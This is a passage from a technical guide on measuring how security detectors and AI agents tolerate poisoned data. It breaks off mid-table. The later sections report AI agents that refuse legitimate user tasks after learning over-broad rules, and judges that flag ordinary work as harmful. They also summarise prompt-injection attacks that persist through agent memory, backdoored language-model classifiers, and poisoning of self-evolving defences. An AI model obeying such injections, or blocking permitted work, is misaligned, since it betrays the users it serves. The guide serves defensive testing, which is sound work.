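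But the area gives equal weight to every false positive rate, including rates that no owner would accept. Rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the curve's width. If recall fell by four percentage points throughout that range and stayed the same elsewhere, the area would shrink by 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, which is the whole drop in this experiment. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends computing the area only up to the highest workable false positive rate. It also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

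To separate the effect of the poison from that of the stricter threshold, a tester would raise the clean detector's threshold until it also flagged 0.9% of benign files, then measure its recall. If it caught 87% of malware at that setting, the poison would account for one point of the loss and the stricter threshold for the rest. If it still caught 94%, the poison would have seriously weakened the model. The nearly unchanged area under the curve makes the first case more likely, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

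Poisoned data could raise a detector's threshold during tuning. Dolejš and colleagues tuned their detector to a target false positive rate of 0.5%. If the tuning data included the mislabelled malware, every such file with a high score would have counted as a false alarm, and only a higher threshold would have removed it. The lightest alteration, adding two import entries, barely disguised the malware. Among the files that newly fooled the attacker's stand-in detector, it lowered the score by about 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the other alterations. A higher threshold could therefore explain why the lightest alteration did the most harm. Dolejš and colleagues suggest instead that lightly altered files lie closer to the boundary between the classes, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

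The cause makes no difference to customers, because the pipeline released a detector that missed 140 of every 1,000 malicious files. A tester should therefore report recall both at the threshold the pipeline set, which shows the harm customers would suffer, and at a fixed false positive rate, which shows whether the model itself got worse. If only the first figure falls, the weak point is how the pipeline sets its threshold.

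To fix the rate at 1%, the tester scores a separate set of trusted benign files with each detector and sets each threshold so that it flags 1% of them. The set has to be large, because 1% of 2,500 files is only 25, and chance alone could easily make that 15 or 35. The tester should also check the rate on the final test files, because a tuned threshold doesn't always produce the same rate on new files. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for 0.5% and got 3.2% even without poison.

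Accuracy can rise even when poisoning has damaged a detector. In the worst run, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.6% on equal numbers of malicious and benign files. But a live detector sees far more benign files than malicious ones. With 100 benign files for every malicious one, accuracy would instead rise from 96.8% for the unpoisoned detector to 99.0% for the poisoned one. Precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, would rise from 23% to 48%. *Dos and Don'ts* uses the same ratio to show how misleading good rates can be. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

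Recall fell less in the runs with more poison. The other four kinds of altered file made up 5.2% to 6.7% of the training data, around twice the share of the most harmful kind, yet recall stayed at 93.0% or above. A tolerance figure for one kind of poison therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. The table doesn't show that extra poison is harmless, because the kind of file and the amount changed together. All five poisoned runs used wrong labels, which were essential to the damage.

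### What the acceptance gate catches and costs

An acceptance gate needs two measurements, the share of poisoned files it stops and the share of clean files it rejects. The filter that Dolejš and colleagues built stopped 95.6% of poisoned files and rejected 15.5% of clean data. They measured the 95.6% on the most heavily altered files, those with eight import entries and eight sections added. Those files had done far less harm than the ones with two import entries.

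Of the filter's three models, the one that examined a file's structure stopped 94.2% of the poison by itself. The model for text strings and libraries stopped 18.4%, and the model for the distribution of bytes stopped 25.0%. Adding these two to the structural model raised the catch rate by only 1.4 points. The byte model also wrongly flagged 17.6% of benign files in the final evaluation, compared with 4.8% for the structural model, so it probably accounts for many of the filter's false positives. Measuring each part of a filter separately can reveal a part that isn't worth keeping.

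Suppose a gate with these rates checks a feed of 100,000 files, of which 3,000 are poisoned. It stops 2,868 poisoned files and about 15,000 clean ones, so five out of six rejected files are clean. The accepted files include 132 poisoned ones, a rate of 0.16%, down from 3% in the feed. Whether that is low enough depends on how the detector responds to small amounts of poisoned data, and for some backdoors 0.16% is far too high.

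The percentage of clean files lost also doesn't show which files were lost. A gate that rejects a file when its models disagree may most often reject unusual files, such as new malware. A tester can measure the effect by running the gate on a feed without poison, training one detector on the files it accepts and another on the whole feed, and comparing their recall on recent malware. The gate may reduce recall more in an ordinary week than the poison would.

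### Damage that an average hides

The damage from widespread wrong labels is usually visible in plain accuracy. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of poison on four kinds of classifier, using three datasets of traffic from the Internet of Things (networked household and industrial devices). Label flipping did the most harm and cut accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression (a simple method that adds up weighted inputs) and a deep neural network were harmed most, while two methods that combine many decision trees were more robust. The effects of the other kinds of poison varied. For example, altering attack records to resemble normal traffic did serious damage on one dataset and little on the other two.

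Nobody needs a special measure to notice a 40% drop. More concentrated damage is harder to see, because accuracy can look excellent even when a detector handles some attacks badly. Before any poisoning, the best classifier that Wulnye and colleagues trained on one dataset had an accuracy of 99.29% but an F1 score of only 74.24%. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

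That dataset contains 33 types of attack, so the classifier probably got many of the rare classes wrong while the common ones kept its accuracy up.

The accuracy delta that Chan and colleagues used compares results file by file instead of comparing totals, so it can show damage that recall partly hides. Suppose a clean detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious files. The poisoned detector misses 110 of those but catches 20 that the clean one missed, for a total of 860. Recall has fallen by 9 points, but the accuracy delta on malware is 110 ÷ 950, or 11.6%. An analyst can also read through the list of 110 files, and if most of them come from one family, the analyst has a good idea of what the poison did.

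*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) shows why results for each attack family matter. The experiment used about 149,500 Android apps, including 14,775 malicious ones from 400 families, and planted backdoors meant to protect one family at a time. The poison was correctly labelled benign apps, which made up 0.1% of the training data. Across ten target families, 74% to 98% of the family's malware evaded detection when it carried the trigger, as did 9% to 66% of other malware with the same trigger. The poisoned models' F1 scores on ordinary apps were between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for the clean model.

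One of the ten families, Mobisec, had 48 samples, so a detector that missed all of them would lose only 0.3 percentage points of recall over the whole collection. Recall is also imprecise for small families, so a tester should report the number of test files next to each family's recall.

Some poisoning attacks target particular files rather than families, so the natural measure of damage is the share of targets whose verdict flips. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* scores its malicious and benign targets separately and averages each score over eight detectors. It also reports the dose both per target and for all 60 targets together. The distinction matters to a tester because a dose that is tiny for one target adds up across 60.

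### Attack success rate

Average accuracy can't reveal a backdoor if no test file carries the trigger, and it barely changes if only a few do. If one malicious test file in 1,000 carried the trigger and the backdoor always worked, recall would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors on images of handwritten digits and clothing. Label flipping visibly lowered accuracy on clean images. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, while accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.2 points for digits and 3.3 for clothing. One digit classifier became slightly more accurate after poisoning, although its backdoor worked on 98.6% of attempts.

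The usual measure for backdoors is the *attack success rate*:

attack success rate = (malicious files with the trigger that the detector marks benign) ÷ (all malicious files with the trigger)

The rate is above zero even without a backdoor. A detector with 86% recall misses 14% of malware anyway, and adding the trigger may disguise some files from any detector. *Jigsaw Puzzle* deals with the first problem by counting only files that the clean model classified correctly. To deal with both, the tester can run the clean control and the poisoned detector on the same files with and without the trigger. Take an invented case:

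| Missed, out of 1,000 malicious files | Without trigger | With trigger | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Poisoned detector | 60 | 800 | 740 |

The attack success rate is 80%, but 100 of the extra misses also occur in the control. The backdoor accounts for the remaining 640, or 64% of the files.

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with real traffic data in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*. Their detector classifies flows, which are summaries of network connections that include measurements such as duration and packets per second. In one test, they planted a backdoor in a single feature, the rate of returning packets, and then searched the trained model for features that could be changed to fool it. Quite small changes to any one of several timing features fooled it about 80% of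 the time. Changing the backdoored feature fooled it 99% of the time, but the change had to be larger, so the feature ranked only 21st by size of change required. It ranked first when they compared the model with a reference model trained on a small trusted dataset. A tester who has a clean control can make the same comparison directly.

### The dose-response curve

Testing a detector with a single dose of poisoned data shows whether it passed at that dose, but plotting damage across several doses also shows how close it came to failing. The plot depends on which doses are tested and how damage is measured.

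*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* has the most complete results for malware. It combines nine doses, from 0.1% to 20% of the training data, with eleven shares of wrong labels, from none to all, and trains a classifier for each of the 99 combinations on each of two datasets. It measures damage by the evasion rate, the share of evasive test files that the classifier marks as benign. On the dataset sorted by malware family, a dose of 0.5% with every label wrong raised the evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8%. The F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 before and after.

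That F1 score overstated the classifier's performance even before poisoning. The clean classifier caught only 27.5% of the malware in the researchers' other dataset, which was sorted by malware type. The researchers attributed the high score partly to overfitting, since the family dataset contains many similar files. A classifier's score on an easy test can stay the same while its performance on harder tests gets much worse.

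The two datasets also show why a curve has to include its starting point. On the dataset sorted by type, the clean classifier already missed 72.9% of the evasive files, so poison could raise the miss rate by at most 27 points. An owner who looked only at the increase would wrongly conclude that this classifier tolerated poison better. Label quality also changed the direction of the curve. The added files generally made the family classifier better at catching evasive malware when at most 10% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse at every dose when 20% or more were wrong.

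The curves for network backdoors start at much smaller doses. Spelter and colleagues report these success rates for brute-force attacks, in which someone tries to get into a system by guessing passwords:

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% |
| 0.002% | 79% |
| 0.005% | 100% |
| 0.010% | 100% |
| 0.050% | 100% |

Accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%. In this series, the backdoor worked about a quarter of the time with 0.001% of the training data poisoned, and needed 0.005% to work reliably. The paper's headline finding, that 0.001% is enough for an effective backdoor, held for some combinations of features. Features that record timing made stronger triggers than features that record packet rates, so the curve also depends on which features carry the trigger. In a training set of ten million flows, 0.001% is 100 flows. A tester should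 report the count alongside the percentage, because an attacker has to produce a certain number of records and may not know how large the training set is.

Wulnye and colleagues found a 40% drop but don't state what share of the labels they flipped, so the result can't be plotted on such a curve. Their results show which classifiers were damaged more by the same treatment, but an owner can't use them to set a tolerance limit.

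Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured a curve in unusually fine steps. The detector was a small language model trained to recognise prompt injections, which are texts that try to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The clean training set had 546 examples. A first series, with one training run at each dose, found a success rate of 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. Lelle then trained three models at every dose from 15 to 24:

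| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success | Standard deviation across three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31% | 9 points |
| 18 | 46% | 14 points |
| 20 | 73% | 17 points |
| 21 | 79% | 16 points |
| 22 | 69% | 22 points |
| 23 | 92% | 2 points |
| 24 | 94% | 6 points |

Mean accuracy on clean examples stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. This detector would have passed a test at 10 poisoned examples alone, although a few more would have made it fail. It makes sense to start with widely spaced doses and then test more doses in the range where the curve rises. The curve also applies to only one model, so an owner who changes the underlying model has to measure it again. With 5 poisoned examples, the attack reached 58% success on a larger version of the same language model but showed no effect on the smaller one.

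The dip at 22 examples is probably noise, since it is hard to see why one more poisoned example would weaken a backdoor. Three runs are too few to be sure.

### How many detectors to train

The unit of replication is the retrained model, because the owner wants to know how the detector that the pipeline trains next week will behave. A test set of 10,000 files measures one detector very precisely, and adding files reduces the error in its score further, but only more training runs show how much the models differ.

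Retraining a model can change the measured attack success rate far more than the choice of test files does. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors in a malware detector and repeated the training with five random seeds. At a dose of 1%, the attack success rate averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across seeds. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 98.7%. The test set had about 4,000 malicious files, so the choice of files adds an error of less than one point to each model's score. An owner who trained once could have seen a success rate of 50% or 95%. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 90% at this dose, well above the five-seed average. At ten times the dose, the average was still 73%, so any effect of the extra poison was too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds.

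Other backdoors give steadier results. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained image classifiers with five seeds for each of four attacks. Success varied by less than half a percentage point for three of the attacks, but ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for the fourth. A tester can't know in advance how much the results will vary, so it is sensible to start with a few seeds and use the spread in their results to decide how many the main test needs. The main test should then use new seeds.

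In Lelle's experiment, one seed determined the poisoned examples, the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Lelle attributes the scatter near 22 examples to which examples were poisoned. That may be right, but the results can't show it because all three things changed together. A tester could find out by changing the poisoned examples and the training seed one at a time.

*Pairing* makes a small number of runs more informative. The tester trains a clean control and a poisoned detector with the same seed and takes the difference, so that whatever the seed does to both models cancels out. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* pairs its models this way by retraining the clean reference models with the same seeds. For the invented malware company of the previous section, the five pairs at the highest dose might look like this, with every detector set to the same false positive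 rate:

| Seed | Recall, clean control | Recall, 3% of partner's labels flipped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 94.6% | 93.5% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 94.8% | 93.4% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 95.2% | 94.1% | 1.1 |
| **Mean** | **95.0%** | **93.8%** | **1.16** |

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data. For paired runs, the 95% interval is

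mean difference ± *t* × *s* ÷ √*n*

where *n* is the number of pairs, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, and *t* is a factor that allows for small samples (2.78 for five pairs). Here *s* is 0.15, so the average loss of recall is 1.16 ± 0.19 points. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the ten detectors as two separate groups, the interval would be ± 0.5 points. Pairing more than halves it at no extra cost.

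The owner's hypothesis was that *every* retrained classifier keeps recall at 93% or above, and all five did. But an interval for the average loss doesn't show how low the next classifier's recall might fall. Recall across the five poisoned runs has a standard deviation of 0.38 points. If it is roughly normally distributed, the next run has a 5% chance of falling below 92.9%, so the company can't rule out a breach even though it knows the average loss quite accurately.

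Counting passes gives an even weaker guarantee. If each run has a probability *p* of breaking the limits, then *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect record solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation is too rough for five runs, where solving the equation gives 45%, so five passes out of five are compatible with a pipeline that fails almost half the time. The company would need 59 passes without a failure to bring the upper bound on *p* below 5%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against reading zero observed events as zero risk to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

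The same rule applies to test files when the question is about one finished detector. Lelle tested each model on 60 malicious prompts. With 5 poisoned examples the trigger never worked, but the true success rate for that model could still be about 5%. If a detector catches all 20 test files from a malware family, its true miss rate for that family could still be 14%. A tester who checks 100 families should also expect about five to show "significant" damage by chance at the 95% level, and should confirm any surprising result with new seeds.

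In the worked case, Dolejš and colleagues report one poisoning step for each kind of file and no repeated training runs. With 2,500 malicious test files, the 95% interval for recall is about 93.8% to 95.6% for the clean detector and 84.7% to 87.4% for the poisoned one. The choice of test files therefore can't explain the fall from 94.7% to 86.0%. The differences among the four milder runs, from 93.0% to 93.5%, are well within the margin of error. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, so it is unknown how far recall would fall if the detector were trained again with another seed.

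All these calculations assume independent runs. Fifty-nine runs on one week's files use independently drawn seeds, but they share the same malware and partner feed, so their success might not carry over to a week with a new outbreak. The company would have to repeat the test on data from different weeks, treating each week as a separate trial, to cover such changes. Even then, the limits would apply only to faults drawn the way the tester drew them, not to poison an attacker chooses deliberately.

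## How are detectors that learn from feedback tested?

The malware classifier in the earlier examples trains on a feed that doesn't depend on what the classifier flagged the week before. Many security systems, however, also learn from the results of their own verdicts. A fault injected into such a system changes what it flags, which changes what people check and therefore what it learns next. The damage can grow or fade after the injection, so the tester has to run the whole loop for several rounds.

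### Three routes for feedback

A detector can learn from analysts' past verdicts, which serve as *labels*. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions, receives far more alerts than it can study, most of them harmless. Its analysts close an alert as benign or escalate it. Customers' reports can also serve as labels. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023), which describes a filter for fraudulent business emails, treats these reports as valuable but noisy, and notes that some customers send more than others.

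Closed cases can also stay in an agent's *memory*. When a new alert arrives, the agent looks up similar cases and reads them before it decides. The underlying model doesn't change, but an old case that was closed wrongly can sway a new verdict.

Finally, an agent can write rules after an incident. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SED, which protects AI agents that use tools. After each task, a language model checks the record of what the agent did for harm. If it finds any, another step turns the episode into a rule with a scope, conditions to look for and a response. Before later tasks, SED adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, SED cut the attackers' success rate from 49% to 0.42%. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a similar defence, in which one component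 rewrites the agent's instructions and another rewrites the rules that block its actions.

A single mistake can do more harm by the third route, because a rule written after one incident can take full effect on the next task. In retraining, one wrong label is mixed with thousands of right ones.

### REFINE, a loop built on analysts' decisions

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tests an alert-triage agent on alerts from a large company's security operations centre. The agent follows a "skill", a written document that explains how to judge one type of alert. A language model drafts the skill from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them. The model then runs the agent on five alerts at a time, studies the mistakes and edits the draft.

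An acceptance gate determines which version goes live. To pass, a version must escalate all 100 alerts that analysts escalated (100% recall). Among the versions that pass, the system selects the one that agrees with the analysts most often. If none passes, all alerts go to people. After release, staff check a sample of the alerts that the agent closed. A single missed threat or a marked drop in accuracy starts a new round of learning on recent records.

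Chen and colleagues tested this on four types of alert, using 150 later alerts of each type. Recall stayed at 100% for three types and fell to 80.7% for the fourth, suspicious processes on computers. One of the 100% results is based on only five threats, so it is weak evidence.

The gate treats the analysts' decisions as correct. If an analyst closes a real attack as benign, the gate counts it as a benign alert, so a skill that fails to escalate it keeps its perfect recall and gains accuracy. The opposite mistake is more restrictive. If an analyst escalates a harmless alert, every acceptable skill has to escalate it too, and probably others like it. Mistakes do more damage when there are few examples. Only eight of the 100 alerts about stolen credentials were threats, so one wrong closure would remove an eighth of the attack examples. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with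 the alerts or the labels, so their results show how the loop copes with ordinary change but don't test its tolerance to poisoned data.

Analysts' verdicts may also be less independent than they look. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI companion for a university's security operations centre. Analysts kept the final decision, but in more than 90% of cases they reused the companion's output in the report that closed the ticket. This is a good result for a tool designed to make its evidence easy to check, but an agent that learned from such reports would be learning from its own output, labelled as analysts' verdicts.

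### How a wrong verdict hides its own correction

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes instructions warning a triage agent that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, perhaps without further human review. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes an alert about a remote-control program that an intruder has installed, and the agent learns to close similar alerts. The agent then closes the next ten alerts the intruder triggers, each of which would have given the analysts another chance to notice the intrusion. If the agent also learns from the records of closed alerts, those ten closures become ten more "benign" labels, and the mistake looks better supported over time.

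*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) studies the general case of a system that sees true labels only for the items it marks positive. Such a system may never correct its mistakes on the items it passes over, even with continual feedback. Wrong blocks can also go uncorrected for lack of true labels. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a company that blocks a new account as fraudulent never finds out whether it was. The block then enters the training data as a case of fraud.

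Random checks can break the feedback loop, but this takes a long time if the team checks few alerts. Suppose the intruder sets off three alerts a week, the agent closes all of them, and the team rechecks a random 1% of closed alerts. It takes 23 weeks to reach a 50% chance that the team has rechecked at least one of the intruder's alerts. If the team rechecks 10%, it takes a little over two weeks.

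If a feedback loop can both miss attacks and escalate harmless activity, the team also needs to sample both what it flags and what it dismisses. Staff who run the business email filter examine 10 to 50 randomly chosen flagged emails each working day. This gives them an unbiased estimate of how many flagged emails are malicious, but it can't reveal missed attacks, because the sample contains no emails that the filter let through. REFINE's checks on closed alerts find missed attacks but not needless escalations.

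People rarely revisit such decisions on their own. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examines nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion so that it ignores certain events. They did this 1,642 times and withdrew exclusions only 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Many of these were surely sensible, and a shared rule collection differs from one company's operations centre. But an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths by choosing the right filename.

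### Wrong labels for one user

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested what happens when a language model learns that one person's alerts are always benign. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on 1,000 invented alerts, of which 850 were benign. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled benign. They then tested each model on ordinary alerts and on other malicious alerts from Alice:

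| Model | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, before fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed all of Alice's alerts. Qwen already dismissed 71% of them in the clean control, so poisoning raised its dismissal rate by only 29 percentage points.

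The poisoned models may have learned to dismiss everyone's alerts, which would explain their accuracy more simply than the targeted backdoor Karlsen and Eilertsen describe. About 85% of the alerts were benign, so a model that called everything benign would score about 85%. Before fine-tuning, Qwen dismissed none of Alice's alerts and scored 17.3%, which is what a model that called everything malicious would score if 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious. The other 82.7% would then be benign, which matches the score of both poisoned models. Results for malicious alerts from other users would settle the question, but the study doesn't report them separately.

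The data also limit the study. Each alert consisted of a name, a short text and a label, and Karlsen and Eilertsen caution that real security logs are far more complex. The experiment shows that this kind of poisoning can work on a small model, but gives little idea of how many wrong verdicts would be needed for it to work in a real operations centre.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that classifiers that detect jailbreaks can also be poisoned when their owners retrain them on collected attacks. Jailbreaks are attempts to get a language model to break its safety rules.

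### Following poison through memory

An agent's memory is easier to inspect than the weights of a retrained model because a tester can read the entries. But if the memory system summarises an injected record in new words, the summary's hash won't match the one in the tester's ledger of injected records, so the ledger doesn't help much.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, deal with this by having a language model look for the poison's meaning. Their benchmark places one malicious instruction in the result of a tool that the agent uses, then lets the agent carry on with other tasks. It measures four things that happen inside the memory:

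- *Insertion* is the share of runs in which the memory contains the poison after the first task, whether word for word, reworded or in part.
- *Retrieval* is the share of later tasks for which the memory returns any of the poison to the agent.
- *Persistence* means that the returned poison comes from the entries written during the first task.
- *Propagation* means that it comes from entries that later tasks created or rewrote.

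The benchmark separately records whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems on 93 sequences of tasks:

| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Later tasks on which the agent obeyed | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
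| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Measuring only insertion would make A-MEM and Graphiti look equally vulnerable, but the agent obeyed the poison nearly three times as often with A-MEM. Graphiti stores much of what happened but returns short facts extracted from it, which can omit the poison. Even when the agent received the poison, it acted on it only about a quarter of the time, or 14% of the time with Mem0.

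Poison can spread from a known bad entry to later ones, which a search for the original record could miss. In A-MEM, 60% of the retrievals that contained poison drew only on the original entries, while the other 40% involved entries from later tasks.

What the memory held before the test also affected the result. On sequences that mixed different kinds of work, Letta's agent obeyed the poison on about 15% of later tasks if it started with an empty memory, but never if the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. A tester should therefore start from a copy of the live system's memory. The percentages come from assistants doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, so they are a poor guide to alert triage, but the same measurements would work there.

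### A correct verdict that produced a bad rule

Feedback can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested SED in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where an agent reads messages, invites people and adds them to channels. They hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED's judge correctly classified the episode as harmful.

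SED then had to write a rule. A good rule would have told the agent to ignore membership changes that come from untrusted content. SED could instead write a rule that treated all membership changes as unsafe, and the agent then refused even when its own user asked for one.

Noor and Jiang used two controls. One was an agent without any learned rules, which completed all nine test tasks and fell for all six injections. This showed that the tasks were possible and the attack worked. The main control was SED with a memory that already included one ordinary injection attack, because a comparison with an empty memory would have mixed up the effect of this particular episode with the effect of having any learned rules. SED's published evaluation used the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes to learn from. A live system has no answer key, so Noor and Jiang let SED's judge decide instead.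 They froze the memory before scoring so that the test tasks couldn't change the rules.

They ran each condition ten times, with Nvidia's Nemotron model as the agent:

| | Clean control | After one poisoned episode |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership and invitation tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Runs that failed at least one of those tasks | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

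The original injection failed in all 60 attempts against the poisoned defence, but an agent that refuses every membership change will also refuse the injected one. Over-blocking can therefore improve a security score. The damage showed up only in legitimate tasks that resembled the attack. Noor and Jiang would have missed it if they had measured only successful attacks and performance on unrelated tasks.

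One episode had the full effect, and further episodes didn't broaden the rule. The dose-response curve is flat above zero, which a tester without a clean control could mistake for tolerance. The rule stayed in memory during later legitimate use, when success recovered only partly.

#### Ten runs or fifty tasks

The ten runs are stronger evidence than the fifty tasks, because the tasks within a run aren't independent. SED learned once in each run, and all five legitimate tasks then used the same frozen memory, so a single broad rule could make several of them fail. The 32 failures could all have come from seven runs, with none in the other three.

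All ten poisoned runs failed at least one task, and none of the ten clean runs did. If the poison had no effect and ten of the twenty runs would have failed anyway, the chance that those ten would be exactly the poisoned ones is 1 in 184,756.

The size of the effect is less certain. Noor and Jiang give a 95% interval of 24% to 50% for task success after poisoning, treating all fifty tasks as independent. If the tasks in a run always succeeded or failed together, there would be only ten independent observations and the interval would be about 14% to 65%. Task success was 36% in the first ten runs and 52% in a second ten, and every run in both batches was affected. The finding that the poison reliably causes some over-blocking is therefore safer to rely on than any one percentage.

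#### Where the attack failed

The poisoning works only if the agent obeys the injected instruction, since otherwise SED has no harmful episode to learn from. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did obey, and the poison harmed it too, though less consistently because SED sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 ignored all eight injections in Slack and all eight in a banking test. However, an attacker needs only one success, and eight failures in eight attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to 31%.

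Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED's learning process, and all of them failed:

- They tried to get an injected instruction copied into a rule, but SED summarised the attack and left the instruction out.
- They added extra memories to crowd out a useful rule, but SED retrieves rules by relevance and still found it.
- They supplied related rules in the hope that SED would merge them into an unsafe one. SED kept or strengthened the protection.
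- They planted false records of harmful actions in ten cases. The judge looked at what the agent had actually done and wasn't fooled once.
- They split a harmful act into harmless-looking steps, and the judge recognised the harm in all three cases.

These results suggest that SED's weak point is how it generalises from an attack, rather than how it recognises one. There are too few cases to show that the other parts are secure.

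#### Two repairs

Both repairs that Noor and Jiang tried act when SED writes a rule. One gives SED a legitimate example that resembles the attack, to show what the rule should allow. The other, an acceptance gate, generates eight legitimate requests of the same kind and checks whether the new rule would block them. It also checks whether the rule depends on who made the request. If the rule is too broad, SED gets two chances to narrow it while still detecting the original attack.

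| Legitimate tasks completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| With a matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the gate for broad rules | 88% | 60% |

The gate did better than the single example on Nemotron but worse on gpt-oss-120b. Chance could explain either gap, so the results show that both repairs help but not which is better. The gate has the practical advantage of producing its own test requests. It also did better on a task that added several people at once, succeeding in eight of ten Nemotron runs, compared with three of ten for the single example.

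Neither repair restored full performance. The gate left one of 25 proposed rules too broad, and the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even though the rule clearly allowed it. To test a repair, the tester therefore has to read the rules and also watch how the agent applies them.

#### Harm without an attacker

SED's judge sometimes classed legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone with access. SED can then learn a restrictive rule from ordinary work. Noor and Jiang observed this in a few scenarios and didn't measure how often it happens.

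Le and colleagues saw something similar when they built SED. In one test, the judge objected to a legitimate task because it involved paying an investigator through a hidden website, and the resulting rules blocked related legitimate work. The agent scored 64.7% on harmless tasks with frozen rules and 63.1% when SED kept learning. The difference is small, but it arose without any poisoned data, so a tester who omits a control run on clean data could wrongly attribute it to an attacker.

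### A feedback test

A feedback test should inject wrong verdicts in both directions and measure both false alarms and missed attacks each time. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a guard that stores examples of what to block and what to allow. The researchers marked harmless requests as harmful, or the reverse, at poisoning rates of 10% and 20%, and ran a clean reference for each direction.

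With 20% poison that marked harmless requests as harmful, false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The opposite poison, which marked harmful requests as harmless and was meant to let attacks through, raised the attackers' success rate only from 2.1% to 2.5%. That may be a single extra success, since the published rates are multiples of 1/240. The same test also raised false refusals from 5.0% to 9.2%, a larger effect that a tester measuring only attack success would have missed.

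A security team could adapt this design to an agent that triages alerts and can block the actions behind them. The tester copies the agent with its current memory and replays eight weeks of recorded alerts, for which a separate team has established the right verdicts. A program plays the analyst and returns the right verdict whenever the agent escalates an alert or blocks an action, except where the tester has planted a wrong one. It returns a verdict on a closed alert only if that alert falls into the usual random check. If it returned a verdict on every alert, the agent would receive corrections that it never gets in real use, and would seem to recover from the wrong verdicts by itself.

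The test should also include a real attack with a correct verdict, because counting wrong verdicts would miss Noor and Jiang's poison. Another condition should contain unusual but legitimate requests and no injected verdicts, to find harm that occurs without an attacker. After eight weeks, the tester freezes the memory and scores the agent on 200 new attacks and 400 new legitimate requests, many of which resemble the attacks.

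Suppose the owner allows at most 20 missed attacks and 16 blocked requests. Ten runs of each condition might give these invented results:

| Injected feedback | Attacks missed, mean of 200 | Legitimate requests blocked, mean of 400 | Runs outside the limits |
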